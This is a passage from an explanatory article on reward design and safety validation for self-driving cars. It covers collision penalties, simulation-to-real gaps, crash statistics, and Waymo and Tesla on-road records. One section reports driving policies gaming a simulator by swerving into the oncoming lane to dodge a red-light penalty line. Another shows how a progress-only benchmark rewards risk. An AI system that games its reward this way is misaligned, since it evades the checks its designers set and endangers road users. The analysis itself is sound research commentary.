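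A heavy penalty causes a different problem once the agent drives well. The variance argument that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made in 2016 applies directly to the 10 km trip. One crash per million km is about one crash in 100,000 trips, so p = 0.00001, and the penalty is r = 100,000. The variance of the return is roughly

p × r² = 0.00001 × 100,000² = 100,000

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 316, while an ordinary trip returns 1. Suppose a policy change improves the average return by 0.01, the value of saving five seconds per trip. An algorithm would need about a billion trips, or 10 billion km, to measure the average to within 0.01 from returns alone. That is six times the distance GIGAFLOW's agents drove in simulation.

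Actor-critic algorithms reduce variance by subtracting the critic's prediction from the return that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that subtracting such a baseline isn't enough, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate when it depends on the same rare crashes. Penalizing near misses helps more, since they are far more common than crashes. Designers can also stage hazards more often in the simulator than they occur on the road, but must then correct for the extra risk or the agent will learn to be too cautious.

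To address the parking problem, Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, such as one trained by imitation. Designers could also begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves, so that the final training stage uses the reward they want. The Lagrangian multiplier λ adjusts in a similar way when crashes exceed a limit.

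The formula for the 10 km trip shows how fast the penalty can rise.

| The policy crashes once every | Driving outscores parking if C is below | Variance of the return at that C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 5 | About 5 |
| 10,000 km | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 km | 100,000 | About 100,000 |

If designers keep C below the limit in the middle column, parking never becomes the better option. But the variance grows with C, so raising C gradually only postpones the problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe. Knox and colleagues left it to later work to test whether agents can learn from a properly weighted reward. Based on these figures, raising the penalty gradually could plausibly take an agent from terrible to mediocre driving. Reaching one crash per million km requires either another source of information about danger, such as near misses, or a safety layer.

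### Whether later rewards pass

In *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined behavioural cloning with an actor-critic algorithm. At each step, their reward function gives 1.5 times the car's forward movement plus up to 0.5 for speed. A collision subtracts 5, and reaching the destination adds 10.

The reward fails the parked-or-crashed test by a wide margin. The full system averaged 415 per drive without any collisions, and only 10 of that came from arriving. A car that crashed halfway would have collected about 200 and lost 5, while a parked car gets 0, so parking would be the worse choice even if every drive ended in a crash at the halfway point. The paper doesn't state the unit of forward movement, but these returns give the same result whether it is metres or kilometres. If it is metres, the collision penalty cancels only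 3.3 metres of driving. If it is kilometres, progress earns almost nothing and the speed term must supply most of the reward.

Yet the full system had no collisions in 30 simulated runs. Its policy chooses a target speed and sideways position, and an optimiser then computes the path under constraints that keep the car clear of obstacles. A reinforcement learning agent without this optimiser drove faster (12.9 m/s against 9.3 m/s) and collided in 10% of its runs. The constraints therefore probably account for much of the safety, although the full system also started from human demonstrations. Thirty runs are too few to reliably detect rare crashes, since a system that crashes in 9% of drives would have about a 6% chance of completing all 30 without one.

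The reward that Jaeger and colleagues designed for CaRL in 2025 also fails, because a car that crashes halfway keeps 50 points for progress and loses 1 for the collision, while a car that stays parked gets 0. They kept the collision penalty fixed, although Knox and colleagues had proposed raising it as the policy improves.

Other recent rewards include a bonus for arriving. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets this bonus at 25 and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these terms alone, a crash scores below parking, so the reward passes. But the bonuses for two arrivals would offset the penalties for five collisions with other vehicles, and the additional reward for progress would offset even more. The penalty agent of Li, Yu and colleagues has a collision penalty equal to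 its arrival bonus, so one crash would cancel out one arrival if we again consider only those two terms.

A reward doesn't need to penalize crashes as heavily if a constraint or safety layer also restrains the car, so failing the test matters most when the reward is the only protection.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its agent learned to drive safely even with a collision penalty of zero, as long as it received no reward after a collision. At each step without a collision, the reward is between 0 and 1 and falls when the scene looks dangerous, which gives the agent a reason to avoid danger before any crash. This supports the idea that early warnings teach an agent more than a rare penalty does. It doesn't show that a zero penalty sets the right trade-off between safety and delay, because an agent can learn to avoid the hazards in its training scenes and still take too much risk when facing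 a long delay.

These few rewards are not a representative sample, and neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes its own. Still, the flaw that Knox and colleagues found clearly persisted after their audit. No reward for which the calculation is possible comes anywhere near a tie at one crash per million km.

### When progress and safety go together

The left-turn example assumes that less waiting means more risk. In *PerlAD*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by removing reward terms one at a time. Their system learns its path by imitation and uses reinforcement learning only to choose a target speed. For each recorded scene, it tries 32 speeds in a two-second simulation in which a neural network predicts how other road users will respond.

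The reward has four terms. Hitting a vehicle subtracts 30, a pedestrian 50 and a traffic cone 10. Crossing a solid lane marking subtracts 10 or 30. Progress along the planned path adds at most 1, and distance from the recorded driver's position lowers the reward. The table gives results on 10 difficult CARLA routes, where the success rate is the share of routes completed with a perfect score.

| Terms in the reward | Driving score | Success rate | Collisions per 100 m |
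|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the recorded driver | 53.6 | 20% | 0.83 |
| The same, plus collisions | 63.5 | 20% | 0.41 |
| The same, plus lane markings | 67.3 | 40% | 0.21 |
| All four terms | 74.0 | 40% | 0.09 |
| All except distance to the recorded driver | 65.7 | 30% | 0.31 |

Adding the collision penalty halved the collision rate, as expected. Adding a reward for progress to the other three terms more than halved it again, from 0.21 to 0.09 collisions per 100 metres. This may be because a car that keeps moving spends less time where others might hit it. The car may also have travelled further, which would lower the rate even if the number of collisions stayed the same.

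The result is suggestive but weak. Ten routes is a very small sample, and the success rate didn't change. The agent also had an incentive to move before the progress term was added, because falling behind the recorded driver already reduced its reward. The progress reward was small, at most a thirtieth of the penalty for hitting a vehicle. The finding fits the Waymo study by Lu and colleagues, where a reward for progress helped only while it was small. Even the best version collided about once every 1.1 km, on routes full of staged hazards.

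### Rewarding progress only on safe paths

Designers can also reward progress only when the car is driving safely. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, used such a reward to fine-tune a model from the Chinese car group Chery. They trained the main model by imitation, froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train two smaller networks that correct the position and heading of its planned path.

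The original reward R is the score of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. It already includes progress, and a collision or leaving the road can multiply the whole score by zero. Ma and colleagues added a bonus:

reward = R + λ × EP × (2 − EP)

EP is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ here is a fixed weight, not a Lagrangian multiplier. The car receives the bonus only if its path passes all four checks, which cover collisions, road edges, time to collision and comfort. When λ is 1, raising EP from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.11 to the bonus, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.01, so the car gains little from going faster when it is already near full progress.

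On 12,146 test scenes, the average score was 88.74 out of 100 without the bonus, 88.84 with λ = 1, and 88.72 with λ = 2. The 0.1-point gain with λ = 1 is probably too small to distinguish from chance, since Ma and colleagues report margins of error of about 0.2 points or more for other comparisons between their systems. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the bonus helped, though it did no visible harm.

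They tried to penalise danger more heavily by subtracting an extra penalty for collisions and for leaving the road, in one version while training the position network and in another while training the heading network. Neither version lowered the average of these two faults. With the penalty in the heading network's training, scenes with a collision fault fell from 204 to 201, but scenes in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 522.

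A heavier penalty doesn't always produce a safer car. The original reward already gave a score of zero to any path with a serious fault. The remaining faults may come from the model failing to detect or predict something, which no penalty can fix directly. The scenes last only four seconds and the other road users follow their recorded movements, so the experiment can't show whether the car would wait a long time or enter a risky gap in traffic.

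### Collisions when the car is ahead of the human

*Lao Siji*, by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), provides evidence about haste from a system that did not use reinforcement learning. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver assistance model, and came third in a 2026 driving challenge run by the chip company Nvidia. The policy drove in simulated copies of real scenes, and software with access to the map then generated corrected paths from the positions it had reached, for the policy to learn from. This is still imitation learning, but the policy drifts off course less than it would with plain behavioural cloning.

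Three versions of the final policy, each tested on 433 scenes, caused 44 front collisions in total. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of them, and in 31 of those the car was ahead of where the human had been, typically by two seconds. Many of the collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic at left turns and stop lines, where the human had presumably waited.

The pattern suggests that the car often went too early, but it doesn't prove that this caused the crashes. The figure should be compared with the scenes that ended safely, because a policy that is usually ahead of the human will also be ahead in most of its collisions. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't brake for a car that arrived early or wait for one that set off late. When Gao, Liu and colleagues made the car stop exactly where the human had, and for the same length of time, its score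 did not clearly improve.

The policy never trained on a reward function, so one cannot be to blame here. But the corrections used in its training could speed the car up and never slowed it down, partly because the benchmark penalises slow driving. The benchmark scores a scene 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, the score rises with progress, up to a maximum of 1. A car that never moves also scores 0, so driving has a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of getting through, however likely a crash is. A developer who selects software by this score has the same incentive as an agent trained on a reward with no collision penalty.

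Front collisions stayed low mostly because of a hand-written rule that limits the car's speed according to the model's estimate of the vehicle ahead. When Gao, Liu and colleagues removed the rule, the number of scenes with a front collision rose from 15 to 76. Every change they made to the final training left the number between 12 and 18.

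## Whether skill learned in simulation holds in rare and dangerous situations

Even a collision penalty of 100,000 has no effect on how a policy handles a hazard that never appears in training. If the simulator contains no flooded underpasses, the policy never loses reward in one, so training hasn't shaped how it will behave there. A limit on the crash rate doesn't cover such hazards either, because training measures that rate in simulated traffic.

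This gap is a strong argument for a separate safety layer, since a rule about safe distances applies even in situations missing from the policy's training. But the layer still depends on correct perception and correct assumptions about other drivers. People who prefer a penalty or a constraint can argue for adding the missing hazards to the simulator, but that works only if the simulated hazards resemble real ones.

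Policies can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. The Tartu team's simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed it. Some cars swung into the oncoming lane, which had no line, and passed the light without a penalty. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* attributes about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected to this detour. A heavier penalty for crossing the line would only have increased the incentive to go around it.

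### Too few dangerous events in the data

Some developers train or test policies in world models, which predict how a scene will change after each action, often as video. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a bias in the recordings used to train these models. When a recording contains a risky situation, the driver has nearly always avoided a crash. A model trained on such recordings therefore learns how near misses end but has hardly any examples of crashes.

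The Wisconsin team tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on recordings of 100 real crashes. Each model was given the image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually drove. Vista generated a crash in 9 scenes and GEM in 12. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide. In Vista's version the van vanishes, and in GEM's the car stops even though its recorded path continues. The team's own model, trained on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and accident videos, generated a crash in 86 scenes.

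A policy trained in a simulated world like Vista's would, on average, receive a much smaller crash penalty than its designers chose. If the simulation shows only 9% of imminent crashes as crashes, a penalty of 100,000 per crash averages 9,000 per imminent crash.

Adding accident videos made the new model occasionally generate crashes where there were none. It did so in 8% of harmless clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. The team judged all these videos by eye.

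They also had a human drive a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart, and afterwards used the world models to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model's predictions favoured braking in all 30 frames examined, and Vista's in 9. These frames came from only six low-speed trials, and neither model controlled the van.

### Simulated road users who give way too easily

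A policy trained by self-play may rely on oncoming cars to make room when it overtakes a slower vehicle. When the Tartu team tested their policies among CARLA's own traffic, some attempts to overtake ended with both cars braking nose to nose and neither making way. Three of the better policy's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane.

Replayed traffic has the opposite fault, since recorded cars never give way. Jaeger and colleagues point out that an earlier policy, given no reward for progress, learned to drive partly because replayed cars crashed into it whenever it stood still. Most real drivers would stop behind it.

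Developers train networks to imitate how real road users respond. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) reports that existing traffic models of this kind are biased towards scenes in which the model controls every vehicle. When a driving policy is being trained, however, that policy controls one of the vehicles. It is also unclear whether a traffic model that scores well on realism benchmarks is suitable for training a driving policy.

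### Sensor images that differ from real ones

Many policies train on a perfect overhead map of the scene, which a real car has to reconstruct from its sensors. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to compare the perfect map with one reconstructed from a single front camera. Road covered 51% of the reconstructed map, when the true figure was 31%. The vehicles and pedestrians on it barely overlapped with their true positions, so a pedestrian stepping off the kerb could appear in the wrong place or not at all.

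The policy succeeded on 57% of simulated drives with the perfect map and its original controls. Controls that would work on a real vehicle reduced this to 37%, and the camera-based map reduced it further to 27%, even after extra training to adapt the policy. Of the 30 drives with both changes, 9 ended in a collision and 13 ended with the car running a red light.

Training a policy directly on simulated camera images takes a lot of computation to render the images, and a policy trained on too many of them may overfit to how the simulator draws the world. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a teacher by reinforcement learning on maps and object positions. A camera-based policy then drove through 3D reconstructions of real scenes and learned to copy what the teacher would have done at each position it reached.

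This raised the driving score of one camera model from 26.5% to 41.8%, but the share of scenes with an at-fault collision also rose, from 10.2% to 23.4%. One explanation is that the car got far enough to meet more traffic, since it drove 0.43 km between failures of all kinds instead of 0.23 km. For a second model, at-fault collisions fell from 18.6% to 13.5%. Both tests took place in simulation, so they don't show how either model would handle real camera images.

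Another response is to deliberately add errors and random variation to training. *DriveZero* (2026) describes mixing recorded errors from a real car's perception system into the training data. The Tartu team randomly scaled each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the scaling in the policy's input. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the same commands.

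### Confident actions on unfamiliar inputs

A driving network produces an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. Suppose a policy chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The network gives each option a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 1, 3 and 0 become about 11%, 84% and 4%. These probabilities don't measure how familiar the situation is, so if a flooded underpass resembles an ordinary wet road to the network, the car may hold its speed with 84% probability even though the policy has never seen a flood.

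*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a milder case in which the car starts close to the edge of the road. A policy trained by behavioural cloning steered too little and drifted off the road. The same planner trained by self-play slowed down and returned to its lane, because it had often been near the edge during training. But a policy trained by self-play learns to recover only from mistakes that the simulator can represent.

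Evidence on unfamiliar roads is mixed. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) reports that policies generally did worse on a driving dataset they had not trained on, especially when it was more varied than their training dataset. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on scenes from Las Vegas scored about as well in other cities as one trained on all the cities. That is encouraging for expansion to new cities, but these are average scores in simulation, and a policy could score well on average while failing at a rare hazard.

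### Driving a real vehicle after training in simulation

Delavari and colleagues found that the vast majority of studies on deep reinforcement learning for driving are still done only in simulation.

*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The team, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, trained a policy on a billion samples in a very simple simulator. The policy's input was an overhead grid that classed the ground as drivable, semi-drivable (such as grass), non-drivable or unknown. On the real vehicles, a separate network built the same kind of grid from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

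The policy drove two vehicles around a 3 km test track, three laps each, past trees, barriers and hairpin bends at up to 33.6 km/h. They covered 17.3 km in total without human intervention. On its last lap, the second vehicle stopped at a narrow gap it had passed through on the previous lap. Rain and fading light had probably made its perception system overestimate the size of the obstacles. In this case, the error made the vehicle stop safely short of its destination.

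*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a method in which the policy drives a simulated car on the onboard computer and conventional controllers make the real vehicle follow it. When the team removed this step, the vehicle failed at the first curve and stopped in front of an obstacle. The team measured its own results but published a video of one vehicle driving three laps. The team leaves other moving road users to future work, so the test is little evidence of how the method would perform in traffic.

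Huang and colleagues tested their camera-based policy on a full-size electric van in December 2025. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials when following another vehicle, 16 of 20 around stationary obstacles, and 15 of 20 at a stop sign, where pedestrians might be near the crossing. The safety driver intervened in 4 of the 20 stop-sign trials, and in 16 of 20 when the van ran a policy trained with a different reward. The system limited the van to 15 km/h, and all the trials took place on one day. The team describes the results as a proof of concept.

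*DriveZero* reports a test closer to everyday driving, in which a policy trained by self-play controlled a car on a crowded urban road. The demonstration shows that such a drive is possible, but gives little evidence of how often a driver would need to step in.

### Generated worlds and Waabi's realism score

Developers also try to make the simulator more realistic. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, the generative model in its Simulator, which produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, add road users, or make the car take a different path from the one it drove. In one example, the model continues a recording of a real encounter with a wrong-way driver as a generated scene. Waymo also uses the model to check whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently.

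The answer is only as accurate as the model's prediction of what the other driver would have done. Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model whose training on a very large and varied set of videos may reduce the bias towards safe endings. But a generated elephant can look real and still move unlike a real one. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Waymo cites unpublished internal benchmarks for its claim to the highest level of realism to date.

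Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, does publish a figure. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World. She is Waabi's founder and chief executive. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* describes the procedure:

1. Record a real truck's drive, including its sensor data and the state of its driving software.
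2. Recreate one moment of the recording in the simulator and let the software drive on from there.
3. Measure how far the simulated drive diverges from the real one.

The score is

realism = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Comparing matched drives is better than comparing overall statistics, because two systems can brake hard equally often for different reasons. But the post doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a score of 99.7% over 300 m means the two paths are 0.9 m apart on average.

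An average can also hide a rare failure. Ninety-nine drives that match perfectly and one that scores 70% would average the same 99.7%. The five examples in the post are all routine, such as changing lanes to let others merge or to take an exit. Accuracy in these situations doesn't establish that the simulator is accurate in a crash, and Waabi can't stage crashes on a motorway to find out. Waabi took the measurements itself, and the post mentions no outside check.

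Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety agency, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models "will most certainly lead to deaths". Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asked where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another. Waabi's paired drives partly address his concern because one drive in each pair is real, but only for situations its trucks have already encountered.

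### Searching for failures with adversarial traffic

Engineers can train another road user to cause a dangerous situation instead of waiting for one to come up. Behzadan and Munir (2018) did this in a racing simulator in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their adversary earned 200 points for hitting the car under test and lost points for being far from it. The adversary took 51 seconds on average to hit a car driven by a learned policy, and 22 seconds to hit one driven by a conventional planner.

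Adversarial tests can show which of two driving systems is harder to ram, but drivers rarely ram other cars on purpose. Any car will crash if the adversary is aggressive enough, so engineers also need to know how often such behaviour occurs on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic on safety-critical moments and corrected the results for how rare those moments are. For example, if a simulator makes dangerous cut-ins 1,000 times as common as they are in reality, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

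Most such methods produce paths for the other vehicles rather than camera images, so they can't test a policy that drives from cameras. The Wisconsin team fed adversarial paths for 158 scenes into their world model, which turned them into video. In the video, vehicles shifted sideways by about 96% of the intended distance and pedestrians by about 84%. When a pedestrian shifts less than intended, the test may be easier than its designers planned.

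Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a stage of testing between simulation and public roads. A real truck drives on a test track while software inserts virtual hazards into its camera and lidar data. This tests the real brakes and onboard computer without endangering anyone, but the simulator still determines how the hazards look and move.

### How many crash-free kilometres are enough

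A large fleet on public roads can avoid the question of realism, but fatal crashes are so rare that the distances become enormous. Suppose a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of r per kilometre. The probability that it drives n kilometres without one is

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet has r fatal crashes per km on average, the probability that it drives n km without one is about 5% when r × n = 3. A tester who sees no fatal crash in n km can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million km, the fleet would have to drive 300 million km without one, and any fatal crash during the test would increase the distance required.

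| Fatal crashes during the test | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million km |
| 1 | 474 million km |
| 2 | 630 million km |

Urtasun estimates that a human-driven truck covers at most 100,000 miles (about 160,000 km) a year. At that rate, 1,000 trucks would need almost two years to complete the shortest test, which is 300 million km without a fatal crash. Even trucks twice as safe as the target, with an average of one fatal crash per 200 million km, would have only a 22% chance of passing.

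By the same formula, a short test can rule out only high intervention rates. The Munich test covered 17.3 km without human intervention, so it rules out only rates above one intervention every 5.8 km.

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain that this kind of calculation assumes that crashes are independent of one another and that their expected number grows in proportion to the distance driven. A fleet that has driven mostly in dry weather breaks the second assumption when it moves to icy roads, because its earlier kilometres no longer represent the risk.

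### What a software update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, driving on the road is evidence only about the software version that did the driving, so frequent updates leave little evidence for each version. If the 1,000 trucks received new software every month, each version would drive about 13 million km. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would show only that the version has fewer than one fatal crash per 4.4 million km.

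Some of the old evidence may still be useful after a small update. If engineers change only the map display, the car should drive as before. The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to contain, because retraining can adjust weights throughout the network. An update meant to improve the car's response to small animals could also change how it judges gaps at left turns.

In simulation, engineers can run the old and new versions of the software through the same million scenes and examine every difference. If the new version crashes less often and introduces no new kinds of failure, that supports the claim that it is at least as safe as the old one. But those scenes may not include a situation that the new version handles worse. A developer who counts kilometres driven by the old version towards the new version's safety record has to justify the assumption that the new version is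 at least as safe, because the 3/n formula provides no evidence for it.

### What simulation can replace

The crash rate is the sum, over all situations, of two factors:

frequency of the situation × probability of a crash in that situation

Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously once every 1,000 km. To keep crashes from cut-ins below one per 100 million km, the car must crash in fewer than one in 100,000 of them. Recording 300,000 crash-free cut-ins on the road would take 300 million km of driving. A simulator can start each test just before the cut-in and skip the uneventful driving.

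But any error in the simulator carries over into the result. If real drivers leave less room than simulated ones, so that the true probability of a crash is one in 10,000, the real rate is one crash per 10 million km, ten times the target. Simulating more cut-ins would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Paired tests can reveal such errors in common situations, where real recordings are plentiful, but are much less able to do so in rare ones.

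How often cut-ins happen also has to be measured in real driving, not in the simulator. Betschinske and colleagues, who worked with and received funding from the car supplier Continental, reviewed ways to reduce the amount of road testing. Several had potential, but all had substantial gaps, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. If nobody has thought to put a situation in the simulator, it is left out of the calculation, and the calculated crash rate will be too low.

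## What vehicles on public roads show about progress and caution

By July 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles (435 million km) without a human driver, according to company figures cited by the website Understanding Robots. Its fleet offers the best test of whether a vehicle trained partly by reinforcement learning can make progress without causing more damage than human drivers do. But Waymo's validation layer, its remote staff and the roads it chooses to serve also affect how often its cars crash, so a good record doesn't prove that the cars' reward function is well designed.

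### How often Waymo's cars crash

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period.

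The researchers first had to make the two sets of crash reports comparable. For most of that period, companies had to report incidents as small as a scraped undercarriage to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, whereas people report only about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 they examined from all companies. Waymo's cars were driving themselves, with no human supervising, in 64 of these.

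That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, so the human rate must be about 4. IIHS gives no confidence interval. If we treat the human rate as exact and the 64 crashes as independent random events, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 59% to 75%. The interval doesn't account for mistakes in judging which crashes count, but even if the researchers had wrongly left out 20 Waymo crashes, the reduction would still be 58%.

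The result varies widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. A company that expands into dense cities may not match the average. The study covers about 80 million km, which is too few to draw conclusions about deaths.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. These were liability claims, which people make when they think the car was to blame, so they are a closer measure than crash counts of what Responsibility-Sensitive Safety tries to prevent.

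### Which crashes driverless cars avoid

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. The comparison requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the danger in the left-turn example, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

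A language model sorted the crash descriptions into types, and its labels matched the structured records in only 74% of the cases that Jang could check. Those records can't confirm which crashes were turns across another vehicle's path. Jang calculates that the model would have to miss more than half of these crashes for its errors to explain the whole difference. An earlier study of 56.7 million Waymo miles, by Kusano and colleagues, also found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Either waiting for larger gaps or driving routes with fewer unprotected turns would produce this pattern.

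Driverless cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck them. This ratio is 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers.

A car that brakes too readily would also get hit from behind more often, which would make this ratio look better than it should. Jang checked for signs of this by looking at how often the car was already stationary on impact.

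| Crash type | Driverless car stationary | Human-driven car stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths that cross | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 64.7% | 6.3% |
| Turn into another vehicle's path | 41.7% | 5.4% |
| Rear-end | 52.1% | 64.6% |

In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were stationary slightly less often than human-driven ones, so Jang finds no sign that timid driving provokes these crashes. This is only weakly reassuring, because a car that brakes sharply for no reason may still be moving when it is hit. The other three rows are harder to interpret, because the driverless car may have stopped to avoid a crash that the other driver then caused, or it may have stopped in the way.

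Injury figures need a further correction because about half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no occupants to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, and they probably also contribute to the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found.

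### Why Tesla's record does not allow the same comparison

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage.

According to Understanding Robots, Tesla began operating a few driverless cars in Austin in January 2026 and had about 25 in Texas by April. By October it had registered 158 Cybercabs there, which have no steering wheel or pedals and so must drive themselves. It had also registered 578 Model Ys as robotaxis, but outsiders don't know how many of those carried a human monitor. In California, every Tesla robotaxi still had a safety driver.

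Tesla's customers drive much further with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but the crash rate of those cars measures the software and an attentive driver together. The driver prevents some crashes the software would have caused, and may switch the system off before a difficult stretch. A low rate is good for the people in those cars, but it doesn't show how often the software would crash without a driver.

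Missing data is a bigger obstacle to judging the safety of Tesla's Cybercabs than fleet size. Waymo's cars average roughly 40,000 driverless miles a year each. At that rate, 158 Cybercabs would cover about 6.3 million miles in a year. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 25 police-reportable crashes at the rate the IIHS figures imply, and cars with Waymo's crash rate would have about 8. Tesla could therefore show within a year or so which crash rate its cars are closer to, if it published its driverless mileage and enough detail about each crash.

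### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

When one of Waymo's early cars reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another car, it always let the other go first, Katherine Bindley of the *Wall Street Journal* recalls in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). By late 2025, Waymo had made its cars what it calls "confidently assertive". A senior director of product management told Bindley that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* quotes the company as saying that the change was "really necessary" to expand in San Francisco.

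The argument has some support. A car that hesitates inside a junction can get hit from behind, as in the simulated scene from Lu and colleagues, and a robotaxi that stops blocks other traffic. Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also points out that traffic rules can conflict, citing the ban on crossing a double yellow line. Censi and colleagues used a similar case to explain why rules need priorities.

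But people also reported behaviour that this argument doesn't justify. SFist's *It's not your imagination* (2025) describes Waymo cars that started rolling before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Others changed lanes without signalling. In San Bruno, police looking for drunk drivers stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, though California law did not yet let them ticket a driverless car. Going first when two cars arrive together keeps traffic moving, but not signalling saves no time and gives other drivers less warning. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and did not intend them to bend any.

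If the change had made the cars much more dangerous, the crash figures should have worsened. In late 2025, Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes. An analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

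These figures make a large increase in danger unlikely, but they can't isolate the effect of assertive driving, because Waymo also made other software changes and moved into new cities during the same period. The two comparisons with the strongest methods, IIHS and Jang, can't isolate it either, since their data stop at the end of 2024, before these reports of assertive driving.

### Cars that passed stopped school buses

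In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo vehicle had driven around a stopped school bus in Georgia (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The vehicle had come out of a side street, passed in front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left around it (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

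In Austin, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing. Waymo began installing a software fix on 5 November, but the district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools during pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend the service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

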